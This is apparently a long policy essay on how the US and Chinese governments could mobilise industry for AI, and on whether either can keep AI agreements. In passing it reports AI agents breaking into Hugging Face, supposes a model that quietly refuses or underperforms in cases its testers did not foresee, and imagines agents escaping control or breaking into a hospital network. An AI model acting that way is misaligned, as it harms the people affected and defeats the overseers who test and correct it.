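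The act also keeps expiring. It lapsed for some weeks in autumn 2025, and a stopgap budget law then moved its next expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, that law also bars the Pentagon from starting new production or raising production rates in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the act for five years but limit priority orders to declared emergencies. The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion in DPA money for 2027, more than nine times what agencies invested under Title III in those seven years.

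China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since July 2010, gives the state much broader powers. The legislature's standing committee can decide on full or partial mobilisation if a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security requires it. In an emergency, the cabinet and the military commission can act first and report afterwards. The state can then requisition property with compensation, order factories to switch to military goods, and control sectors that include finance, energy and information networks. The American act once gave the president some similar powers, but by 1953 Congress had let four of its seven titles lapse, including those for seizing equipment and controlling wages and prices.

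Beijing has not publicly ordered a mobilisation under its law. In a war it could presumably use the law to take over Alibaba's data centres, but the law would help much less in getting Alibaba's engineers to train a better model.

### Making more of something that exists

On 27 March 2020, when American hospitals feared running out of ventilators, President Trump told the health department to use the DPA to make General Motors build them. The company had announced a week earlier that it was working with Ventec, a ventilator maker. The department's $489 million contract required 30,000 ventilators by the end of August, and General Motors delivered them on time. The Congressional Research Service (2020) lists a second order, dated 8 April, for 43,000 ventilators from Philips by December at $646.7 million. The department ended the Philips order early, after House investigators said the department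 had overpaid.

General Motors would probably have built ventilators without the order, though perhaps fewer or later. The DPA's effect is clearer further down the supply chain. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) counted 73 rated contracts and orders by September 2021, which gave priority to the delivery of more than 800 million N95 respirators and supported vaccine production. Another 60 projects expanded production and raised the country's N95 capacity by more than 50 million a month. Companies told GAO that they got materials sooner and expanded faster than they could have alone, but GAO interviewed only a small sample, all of which had received DPA awards.

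But a priority rating only changes which orders are filled first. In 2020, more than ten companies with rated orders were competing for meltblown fabric, a material that respirators need. Their ratings gave them little advantage over one another, and agencies had to start meeting to resolve the conflicts. The government's only allocation order of that period made two companies sell it a shipment of masks they had imported.

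China made about half the world's masks before the pandemic. Its state planning agency reported that daily output rose about twelvefold in February 2020, to 116 million. Most were simple masks, but 1.66 million a day were medical N95s, or about 50 million a month. The United States took until September 2021 to add about that much capacity, although the US figure is an increase and the Chinese figure is a total.

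China combined orders with purchase guarantees. The state-owned oil group Sinopec built lines to make mask fabric, and the government promised to buy whatever companies could not sell after the emergency. The private carmaker BYD was making 5 million masks a day by mid-March. This guarantee is similar to what Title III of the US Defense Production Act allows, and it raised output so much in China because the machine makers and fabric suppliers were already nearby.

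### Whether autocracies mobilise faster

Researchers have tested the general claim mostly on lockdowns and wars. Carl Benedikt Frey, Chinchih Chen and Giorgio Presidente compared 111 countries in 2020, using an index of how strict each government's rules were and phone data on people's movements. Autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns, but for rules of the same strictness, movement fell about 20 percent more in democracies. In a 2020 study of rich countries, Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues found that stronger democracies were slower to adopt measures such as school closures.

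Together these results suggest that autocracies decide faster, and that people in democracies comply better once their governments have decided. But both studies concern restrictions on citizens, such as school closures, which are more like stopping a company than getting one to build.

The evidence from wars bears more directly on production. *Democracies at War* (2002), by the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, examined wars between states since 1816 and found that democracies won more than nine in ten of the wars they started, against about six in ten for dictatorships. Democracies mostly chose wars they were likely to win, and their soldiers fought better. The book did not find that democracies won by producing more.

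The economic historian Mark Harrison's figures for the Second World War support both the view that autocracies command a larger share of their economies and the view that market economies have more to draw on. In 1943 Germany devoted 70 percent of its national income to the war and the Soviet Union about 61 percent, compared with 42 percent in the United States. But American factories built about 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, and German factories about 40,000. The US government achieved this partly through command, banning the production of civilian cars in 1942, and it paid for most of the new war plants. A rich market economy can therefore adopt wartime controls too, at least when voters accept that the country is at war.

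American officials often cite a more recent comparison from 2022, when Major General Cameron Holt, who oversaw contracting for the US Air Force, said that China was acquiring advanced weapons "five to six times" faster than the United States. Press accounts of the speech do not list the programmes behind the ratio, but public dates allow a rough check.

| Programme | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Time |
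|---|---|---|---|
| J-20 fighter (China) | First flight, January 2011 | In service, 2017 | About 6 years |
| F-35 fighter (US) | First flight, December 2006 | First version in service, July 2015 | 8.6 years |
| Carrier *Fujian* (China) | Launch, June 2022 | In service, November 2025 | 3.4 years |
| Carrier *Gerald R. Ford* (US) | Launch, November 2013 | In service, July 2017 | 3.7 years |

Going by these dates, China was about 1.4 times as fast with the fighter and 1.1 times as fast with the carrier. Two pairs are a small sample. A first flight or launch also comes late in a programme, so China may have saved more time in the earlier stages, which it keeps secret. But even then, a fivefold advantage would be hard to reach. GAO found in 2025 that a major American weapons programme takes almost 12 years on average to deliver anything usable. One-fifth of that is under two and a half years,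 and no known Chinese fighter has gone from approval to service that quickly.

The claim fits quantities better in some industries. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, China's largest state shipbuilder built more commercial tonnage in 2024 than all American shipyards had built since the Second World War, so "five to six times" is too low for shipbuilding. Chinese yards are good at this because they have built ships for export for decades. Any government with such yards would find it easier to expand its navy.

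### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the American government set out to get a Covid-19 vaccine much sooner than companies would normally produce one. Before then, the fastest new vaccine had taken four years to go from the laboratory to the public, according to *Lessons for the HIV response from structural innovations catalysed by COVID-19*. Clinical development of the first Covid vaccines took about seven months.

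Warp Speed used both push and pull funding. Push funding pays for research and factories whether or not the product works, while pull funding pays only if it does. The main form of pull funding is an advance purchase. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses if the company developed a working vaccine.

Suppose a company thinks its vaccine has a one-in-three chance of working and must spend $300 million on a production line before it knows. To break even on average, it needs a successful vaccine to bring in $900 million after other costs. Ordinarily the company would wait for trial results before building, which protects its shareholders but delays production by months. A guaranteed order removes the risk that buyers will not come or will force the price down, and push funding can remove the company's financial risk if the vaccine fails. Pfizer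 took no federal development money, so it bore the risk of failure itself. Moderna received both a guaranteed order and push funding.

The programme also limited its risk by backing vaccines that worked in different ways, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). It chose six, and five were in large-scale production by January 2021, before regulators had authorised most of them. The government put one leader in charge of each product, with authority to release money quickly. *Maintaining Warp Speed* reports that industry leaders preferred this to the usual committee of agencies. The purchase orders came to $29.2 billion, according to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*.

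Regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. The programme had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but the two companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month. Even with funding and priority ratings, they could not quickly get trained staff or scarce supplies.

The government also gave up much of its leverage in its hurry. *The NIH-Moderna Vaccine* argues that the programme's negotiators failed to get binding concessions in return for public money, so Moderna ended up with the factories, the know-how and the key patents. In July 2023 the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, could only write to Moderna and Pfizer asking them not to raise prices. Harder bargaining might have produced better terms, but it might also have caused weeks of delay in 2020, when thousands of Americans were dying every week.

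China's vaccine effort began at about the same time as the American one. Its companies, some of them state-owned, mostly used killed virus, a method they knew well. The state gave vaccines to soldiers and essential workers from the summer of 2020, before trials had finished, and approved one for general use at the end of December. By mid-June 2021 China had given about seven doses for every ten people, and the United States more than nine. A Brazilian trial found one of the main Chinese vaccines about 50 percent effective against illness, while Pfizer's was 95 percent effective in its own trial. China approved its first domestically developed messenger RNA vaccine, the newer type made by Pfizer and Moderna, only in March 2023.

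Beijing was therefore about as fast as Washington with a familiar technology and more than two years slower with a new one. The American success relied partly on foreign technology, since Pfizer's vaccine came from the German company BioNTech. Warp Speed could buy it because its offer was open to any company that could deliver a vaccine.

The vaccine contracts were easy to write because officials could define success in advance as a vaccine that passed its trials. They could also set a clear test in advance for some AI tools, such as a system that finds a known class of software flaw. But a promise to buy changes less where investors already pay for construction, as they do with American data centres.

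### China's chip drive

Beijing has worked for more than a decade toward a harder goal, a chip industry that does not need foreign suppliers. It does this mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip makers and their suppliers. The finance ministry, state banks and state companies supply most of the money.

| Round | Started | Capital |
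|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan (about $21 billion) |
| Second | 2019 | 204 billion yuan (about $29 billion) |
| Third | 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) |

The three rounds of chip funding total about 687 billion yuan ($97 billion). Amazon alone planned to spend over twice that in 2026, though local governments and private investors added to the Chinese total. A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), nearly all of it from the third chip round.

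Some of the money was misused. In July 2022 the party's anti-corruption agency announced investigations into Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that managed its investments. In May 2025 a court gave a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other crimes to Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that the fund had backed. Local officials wasted money too. Wuhan Hongxin, a start-up that planned to invest 128 billion yuan with a local government's support, had collapsed by 2021 without producing a chip.

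The fund also had successes. It owns shares in SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which made an advanced processor for a Huawei phone in 2023 even though American export controls denied it the best equipment. Waste alone does not show that the policy failed, since Warp Speed also paid for vaccines that had little success. Corruption is a better reason to doubt the policy, because it suggests some managers chose projects for the wrong reasons.

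Chinese chipmakers needed customers, but AI developers preferred Nvidia's chips, so officials put pressure on the buyers. On 31 July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed security risks in its H20 chip. In August, officials asked large technology companies to explain why they needed H20s, and in September the regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. American restrictions had already cut those sales, but Chinese companies mostly avoided even the chips that Washington allowed.

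Chinese officials found it easier to persuade companies not to buy one chip than to get them to train models on another. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of its R1 model in January. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them but ran into unstable hardware, slow connections between chips and weaker software. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running the finished model). The problems delayed the model's release. By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly getting around such difficulties by training models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres.

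The pressure may have worked later. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which used only Chinese chips, came out about ten months after the reports of DeepSeek's failure. Meituan is only one company, and nobody outside it knows how much more it spent on training than it would have with Nvidia's chips.

China still makes few advanced AI chips. It produced more than 480 billion chips of all kinds in 2025, but most were simple ones for products such as cars and household appliances. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number. Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei's AI chips would supply about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. McGuire supports export controls, which a large gap helps to justify, but Huawei's own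 production plans are also consistent with a large gap.

The next obstacle is the machine that prints the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen, helped by former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced the right kind of light but had not made working chips. The government aimed to produce working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from a prototype to commercial production. If China does it in five to seven years, that will be strong evidence that a determined state can catch up quickly once someone else has shown it can be done.

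### Whether Washington could order a different model

The American government has used the DPA on AI developers only to collect information. President Biden's 2023 order on reporting large training runs relied on Title VII, and Republicans criticised even that as overreach. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a much stronger threat, saying the Pentagon might use the act to force the company to tailor its model to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

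Whether that would be legal depends on the exact demand, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains. The government could ask for three different things:

- Priority access to Claude as Anthropic already sells it. This use of Title I is well established.
- Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. The government would say that this is the same product on different terms, and the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would say that it offers no such product to anyone.
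- A retrained Claude without the restrictions built into the model. This looks much more like a new product, and the act does not clearly say that a company must make one.

Commerce Department rules let a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Courts are also wary of agencies that claim sweeping powers from vague wording. But the Defense Production Act (DPA) defines services to include developing critical technology, which might cover retraining. Rozenshtein compares the case with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge refused one of those requests. The DPA would give the government a firmer basis than the FBI had, because Congress wrote it to compel production. A company could still argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects,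 and no court has settled that question.

Refusing is a crime, so Anthropic would probably have had to comply under protest while it asked for an emergency court order. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the threat, and by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped it in favour of the supply-chain designation, according to Lawfare.

Even a legal order would have been hard to enforce. General Motors could not easily have passed off a broken ventilator as a working one, but a model can do well on every test officials think of and still refuse or perform badly in a case they did not foresee. A reluctant company would have little reason to look for such cases. The government might do better to demand a copy of the weights and retrain the model itself, if it could find engineers to do it.

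Priority ratings could matter more for chips than for models. An agency building its own data centre could put a rating on its order for Nvidia's processors and get them before Microsoft or Meta. The government would get computing power sooner, but it would delay the companies whose models it also wants.

In September 2026 Trump said that the Defense Production Act and other existing laws already gave the government power to restrain dangerous AI (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Experts warned that nobody had tested these laws on frontier models. The act is also an odd choice for restraining AI, since Congress wrote it to get goods produced.

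### Discovering something new

In *Why China Succeeds*, Xia (2026), an economist at Peking University, credits most of China's progress to the Communist Party's ability to mobilise people and resources, which it developed in the revolutionary wars. One of Xia's main examples is the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" programme, under which China, then a poor country, tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970. The effort was remarkable, but other countries had already done all three, so China's scientists knew each was possible.

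The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is a better example of mobilisation for something new, and a democracy ran it. The American government spent about $2 billion and relied on private companies, among them the chemical maker DuPont, which took a fee of one dollar above its costs. Nobody knew which way of producing the explosive material would work, so officials funded several at once. Warp Speed likewise funded several vaccines at once. The science was well advanced before either programme began. Physicists had discovered fission in 1938, and the messenger RNA vaccines drew on decades of publicly funded research.

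AI has so far developed with less government direction. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and no government ordered it. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had adapted to comply with American export rules. Jin and colleagues found that after the export controls of 2022, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. Their evidence is a correlation, and researchers everywhere had reasons to want cheaper models. But if the controls did contribute, Washington unintentionally changed what Chinese companies invented, probably more than Beijing's deliberate efforts did.

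When nobody knows what will work, a government's best option is to let many capable teams try different things. Both countries have such teams, and both governments have recently hindered them. Beijing pushed DeepSeek towards chips that delayed it by months, and Washington's June order barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the company's newest models.

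## What happens to theories that treat a state as a single actor

Washington's June order on Anthropic's newest models also affected the American government. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 24 June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) could no longer use Mythos 5, although the agency had reportedly wanted emergency controls. Different government offices would have given different answers that month about what the United States wanted to do with Mythos.

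Many theories of international relations assume that a state is a unitary actor, meaning that it has one set of aims and acts as one. Newspapers do the same when they write that Beijing wants something. For AI, this assumption matters most when the US and Chinese governments make promises to each other, because companies own the models.

### Why theorists simplify

*Theory of International Politics* (1979), by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, is the best-known defence of treating a state as a single actor. Waltz compared states to companies in a market. An economist explaining prices can treat each company as one decision-maker and ignore quarrels between its departments, because companies that misjudge the market lose money or close. States have no government above them to protect them, so Waltz expected states in similar positions to behave alike, whatever went on inside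 them. He knew that real states are not single actors, but thought theorists should judge an assumption by how much the resulting theory explains. His theory explains broad patterns, such as why states tend to balance against a very strong rival, but he did not expect it to predict one government's policy in a given year.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", is how much a team minds losing. A disaster gives everyone 0.

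Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is also below s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets s(1 − e). The rival has no reason to overtake if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which holds when s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is higher. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, its safety level is 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster.

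The teams in this model could be companies or countries. Using it with two teams, the United States and China, treats each country as a single actor, and this changes the result. The American lead over China is several months, but the leading American companies are much closer to one another. Suppose the top company is 0.05 ahead of the next American one, and enmity between them is 0.2. Its safety level is then 0.25, half of what the two-country version predicts. The two versions give the same result only if American companies mind losing to each other a sixth as much as they mind losing to a Chinese company.

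### Divisions inside each government

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, challenged the assumption that a state acts as a single actor in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He explained the same events first as the choices of rational states, then as the output of organisations following routines, and finally as the result of bargaining among officials. Soviet crews laid out their missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home and did little to hide them, which helped American analysts recognise them. This was poor strategy for a secret deployment, but it was consistent with an organisation following its routines. The bargaining explanation, usually called bureaucratic politics, predicts that officials will take positions that suit their departments, and that policy will depend on which powers each of them holds.

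A dispute in Washington in November 2026 fits the bargaining explanation well. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, was accused of illegally shipping advanced chips to China, which it denied. The Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put the company on an export control list, according to Catalini and Rugaber's *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026), but the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the matter in the White House Situation Room. Bessent then complained on television that Commerce "has the pen" over the decision.

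If the United States is treated as a single actor, the explanation is that it held back to protect its relations with China. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*, President Trump did say that acting could cause a "blow-up with China", but he added that he understood "both sides of it". This explanation leaves out that one department could hold off the Treasury, State, Defense and the trade office for months because it had the legal power. Even the president's instructions were unclear. On 13 November Bessent said Trump wanted China to receive no Nvidia chip above the H100. A week later, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that China could buy the more powerful H200 with a licence.

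In 1972 the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued against Allison that presidents choose their officials and can overrule them, so explaining policy by quarrels between departments can excuse the president. The objection applies here, since Trump could have ordered Lutnick to list Megaspeed. Bureaucratic politics explains more when a president is undecided or has not noticed the problem.

The government has been just as divided over Claude. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but that by June other agencies were asking for Mythos and getting no guidance from the White House. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment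 since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

In *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), Andrew Moravcsik proposed a liberal theory in which a state's aims come from society and a government represents whichever groups have gained influence over it. If he is right, AI companies help decide what their governments want from them. Chinese developers, for example, got many of their requests into the October export draft.

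The theory also explains why governments within one country disagree, because different voters elect them. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Four months earlier, OpenAI was offering the federal government a 5 percent stake.

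The main alternative to treating China as a single actor is "fragmented authoritarianism", which Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set out in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy projects. They found that authority below the top was divided. A ministry and a province had the same rank, so neither could give the other orders, and a project moved forward only when enough ministries and provinces agreed or a top leader intervened. Officials argued for decades over the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze. Hubei province, downstream, would gain flood protection, while Sichuan, upstream, would lose land and have to resettle most of the people the reservoir displaced.

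Xi Jinping has since moved many decisions into party commissions, but Asia Society finds that he has also spread AI policy among several senior leaders instead of giving it to one:

- Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has oversight of internet control and a role in national security.
- Ding Xuexiang oversees science, innovation and economic planning.
- He Lifeng runs finance and the trade talks with Washington.
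- Zhang Guoqing manages industry and state-owned assets.

China's armed forces follow commercial AI through their own channel. Public security officials and the internet regulator have overlapping powers over AI's security risks. The state planning agency may take over a sensitive case that the commerce ministry opened, as happened with Manus. State investors have other aims. A city whose fund owns part of Moonshot or StepFun earns more if the company sells abroad, so it has reason to oppose export rules that the commerce ministry might favour.

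Lieberthal and Oksenberg studied economic projects, where bargaining is easier than it would be over the party's security. Xi can also end any dispute he takes up. Nobody in the United States has that power, because a president cannot order California to drop a lawsuit. But Xi has limited time, and officials who bring him a dispute risk losing it. Many disagreements in Beijing therefore probably last as long as those in Washington, with less of the argument in public.

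### A pause that every company must keep

These divisions make it harder for a government to keep an agreement. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains with the other government and also with the people at home whose consent the deal needs. The "win-set" is the range of deals those people would accept. A large win-set makes agreement easier, but a small one can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that nothing more would pass at home. Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, when a government breaks a promise because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, when it cannot keep the promise. For example, President Woodrow Wilson negotiated the League of Nations in 1919, but the Senate kept the United States out of it.

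The people who have to go along with an AI deal include company managers. In an invented example, two countries discuss pausing the training of more powerful models. For each country, racing is worth 2. Pausing is worth 3 if all the rival's companies also keep to the pause, but 0 if any of them breaks it and gets ahead. If p is the probability that all of them keep to it, pausing is worth 3p on average, which is more than 2 only if p is above two thirds.

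A rival that acts as a single actor and keeps its word 90% of the time easily passes this test. If the rival government instead depends on several companies, each of which independently keeps its word 90% of the time, the chance that they all do is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of companies.

| Companies that must hold | Chance that all hold | Average payoff from pausing | Better than racing? |
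|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.70 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.73 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.97 | No, narrowly |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.77 | No |

A country with three such companies is therefore worth pausing with, while a country with five equally reliable companies is not. The United States has roughly three companies at the very front, and China has at least five serious developers. If each American company holds with a probability of 0.9, each of five Chinese companies would have to hold with a probability of about 0.94 for the two groups to be equally reliable. People who think the party-state has firmer command would say it can achieve this. But neither government has much practice in stopping a training run, which is harder to see from outside than a public service.

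Multiplying the chances assumes that the companies decide independently, which is unlikely when they are under one government. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the government enforces the pause strictly and all five companies hold. Otherwise, each company decides separately and has a 50 percent chance of holding. Each company still holds 90 percent of the time, but the chance that all five hold rises from 59 percent to about 81 percent, and pausing becomes worthwhile again at 2.42. A government that controls something every company needs, such as chips or electricity, links their decisions in this way.

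The companies' decisions can also be negatively correlated. A company may be most tempted to break the pause when it expects its competitors to keep it, because it would then gain a bigger lead. If each of the five companies keeps the pause with probability 0.9 but their decisions are linked in some unknown way, the chance that all five keep it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The assumption that a state is a single actor corresponds to the top of that range.

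The payoff of 0 is pessimistic, because a country that notices a breach early can start racing again before it has lost much. If the payoff from a broken pause were 1.5 instead, the pause would be worthwhile whenever p was above one third, and the five independent companies would easily meet that threshold. In this example, early detection helps more than making each company slightly more obedient.

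### When the simplification is good enough

The assumption that a state acts as one holds best in a crisis. A few people at the top take over decisions that they normally leave to departments, and companies that would otherwise bargain over a rule are less likely to resist an emergency order. Governments also mostly need companies to stop doing something, and the US and Chinese governments have both shown that they can halt a public service quickly. Anthropic obeyed the June directive even while it was suing the Pentagon.

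But much still went wrong in the Cuban missile crisis, which Allison studied. On 27 October 1962, while John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev were both looking for a way out, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. The same day, another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Both leaders chose not to treat these incidents as deliberate acts by the other side, partly because they commanded the forces involved and could expect the incidents not to be repeated.

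Governments may also treat a rival state as a single actor when it is not one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that adversaries may believe American companies are close to the state even if the links are weak. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power. American officials have drawn a similar conclusion about Huawei and the Chinese state. A model that treats each state as a single actor may therefore be better at predicting how a frightened government will behave than at describing the government it fears.

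Patell and Guest argue that promises may also be less convincing because a state's aims can change when new people take office, or when the same people gain more power. Models of how states signal their intentions usually give each state a fixed "type", such as aggressive or restrained. But a rival may believe this president's promise and still doubt the next one's, so a signal that would be convincing from a state with fixed aims may fail.

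### What the 2026 dialogue can promise

The first official American-Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks ended after a change of American president. Accounts differ on who took part. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes American technical experts meeting Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society argues that neither side sent people from institutions with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. In the United States, the security agencies have more authority than CAISI but know less about testing.

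Trump and Xi agreed to a new AI dialogue in May 2026, but only Beijing formally announced it at the time, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails while competing. The first round took place in September as part of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements, set side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

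Trade officials lead the talks on both sides, and neither the US Treasury nor China's commerce ministry is responsible for testing models. Asia Society doubts that Chinese negotiators can commit the military, the security services or the planning agency. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has more access to the president than most officials, but he spent November complaining that another department would not act.

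The promise that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen in November may be the easiest to keep. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Each government commands its own armed forces, so it can comply without a company's consent. But the wording leaves open whether AI may act autonomously in smaller operations, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether a human had really decided. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for coordination on safety.

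The governments could also share methods for testing models, which Bessent named as an aim in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides benefited, and Washington could share the designs without exposing secret weapons information. CAISI could likewise share some of its own tests without asking a company.

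It is less clear who would receive them. China's AI Safety and Development Association, which Western experts often treat as CAISI's counterpart, is a network of institutes and does no testing itself, though several of its members do. CAISI's position is also unstable. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic.

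The incident channel depends much more on companies. Before Washington can warn Beijing that an American model has escaped control, the developer has to notice and tell someone. California's law sends such reports to the state, so state officials might know before anyone in Washington. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but a model can misbehave without causing one. The information would then have to pass from the internet regulator to whoever runs the channel. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who that would be or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

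A company also has reasons not to warn a foreign government. A warning would reveal what the company's model can do, and might bring a lawsuit or an investigation at home. Chinese officials who fear blame may also delay reporting bad news, as they did during the campaign against technology companies.

The channel would be most useful if one country's AI accidentally attacked something in the other. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments could easily mistake such incidents for intentional escalation. If an AI agent that a Chinese company was testing broke into an American hospital's network, Beijing would want to say that a private company had made a mistake. American officials who believe the party commands every Chinese company would doubt this, but they would have less reason to if Chinese companies were known to defy the party.

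Beijing's reputation for controlling its companies makes its promises about them more believable and its denials less so. Washington's court fights with Anthropic help persuade Beijing that American companies act independently, but they also give Beijing a reason to doubt that Washington could make those companies keep a pause. Neither government can change its reputation quickly, but both could make their denials easier to check. A warning that named the company and the model and included technical records would let the other side's experts test the explanation.

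Companies and researchers could pass on some of this information without waiting for diplomats. A divided state therefore has more people who can talk to the other side, even though it makes fewer reliable promises. Bucknall and colleagues note that companies and researchers often cooperate across borders for reasons unrelated to their governments' rivalry, such as shared expertise or the need to make products work together. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country.
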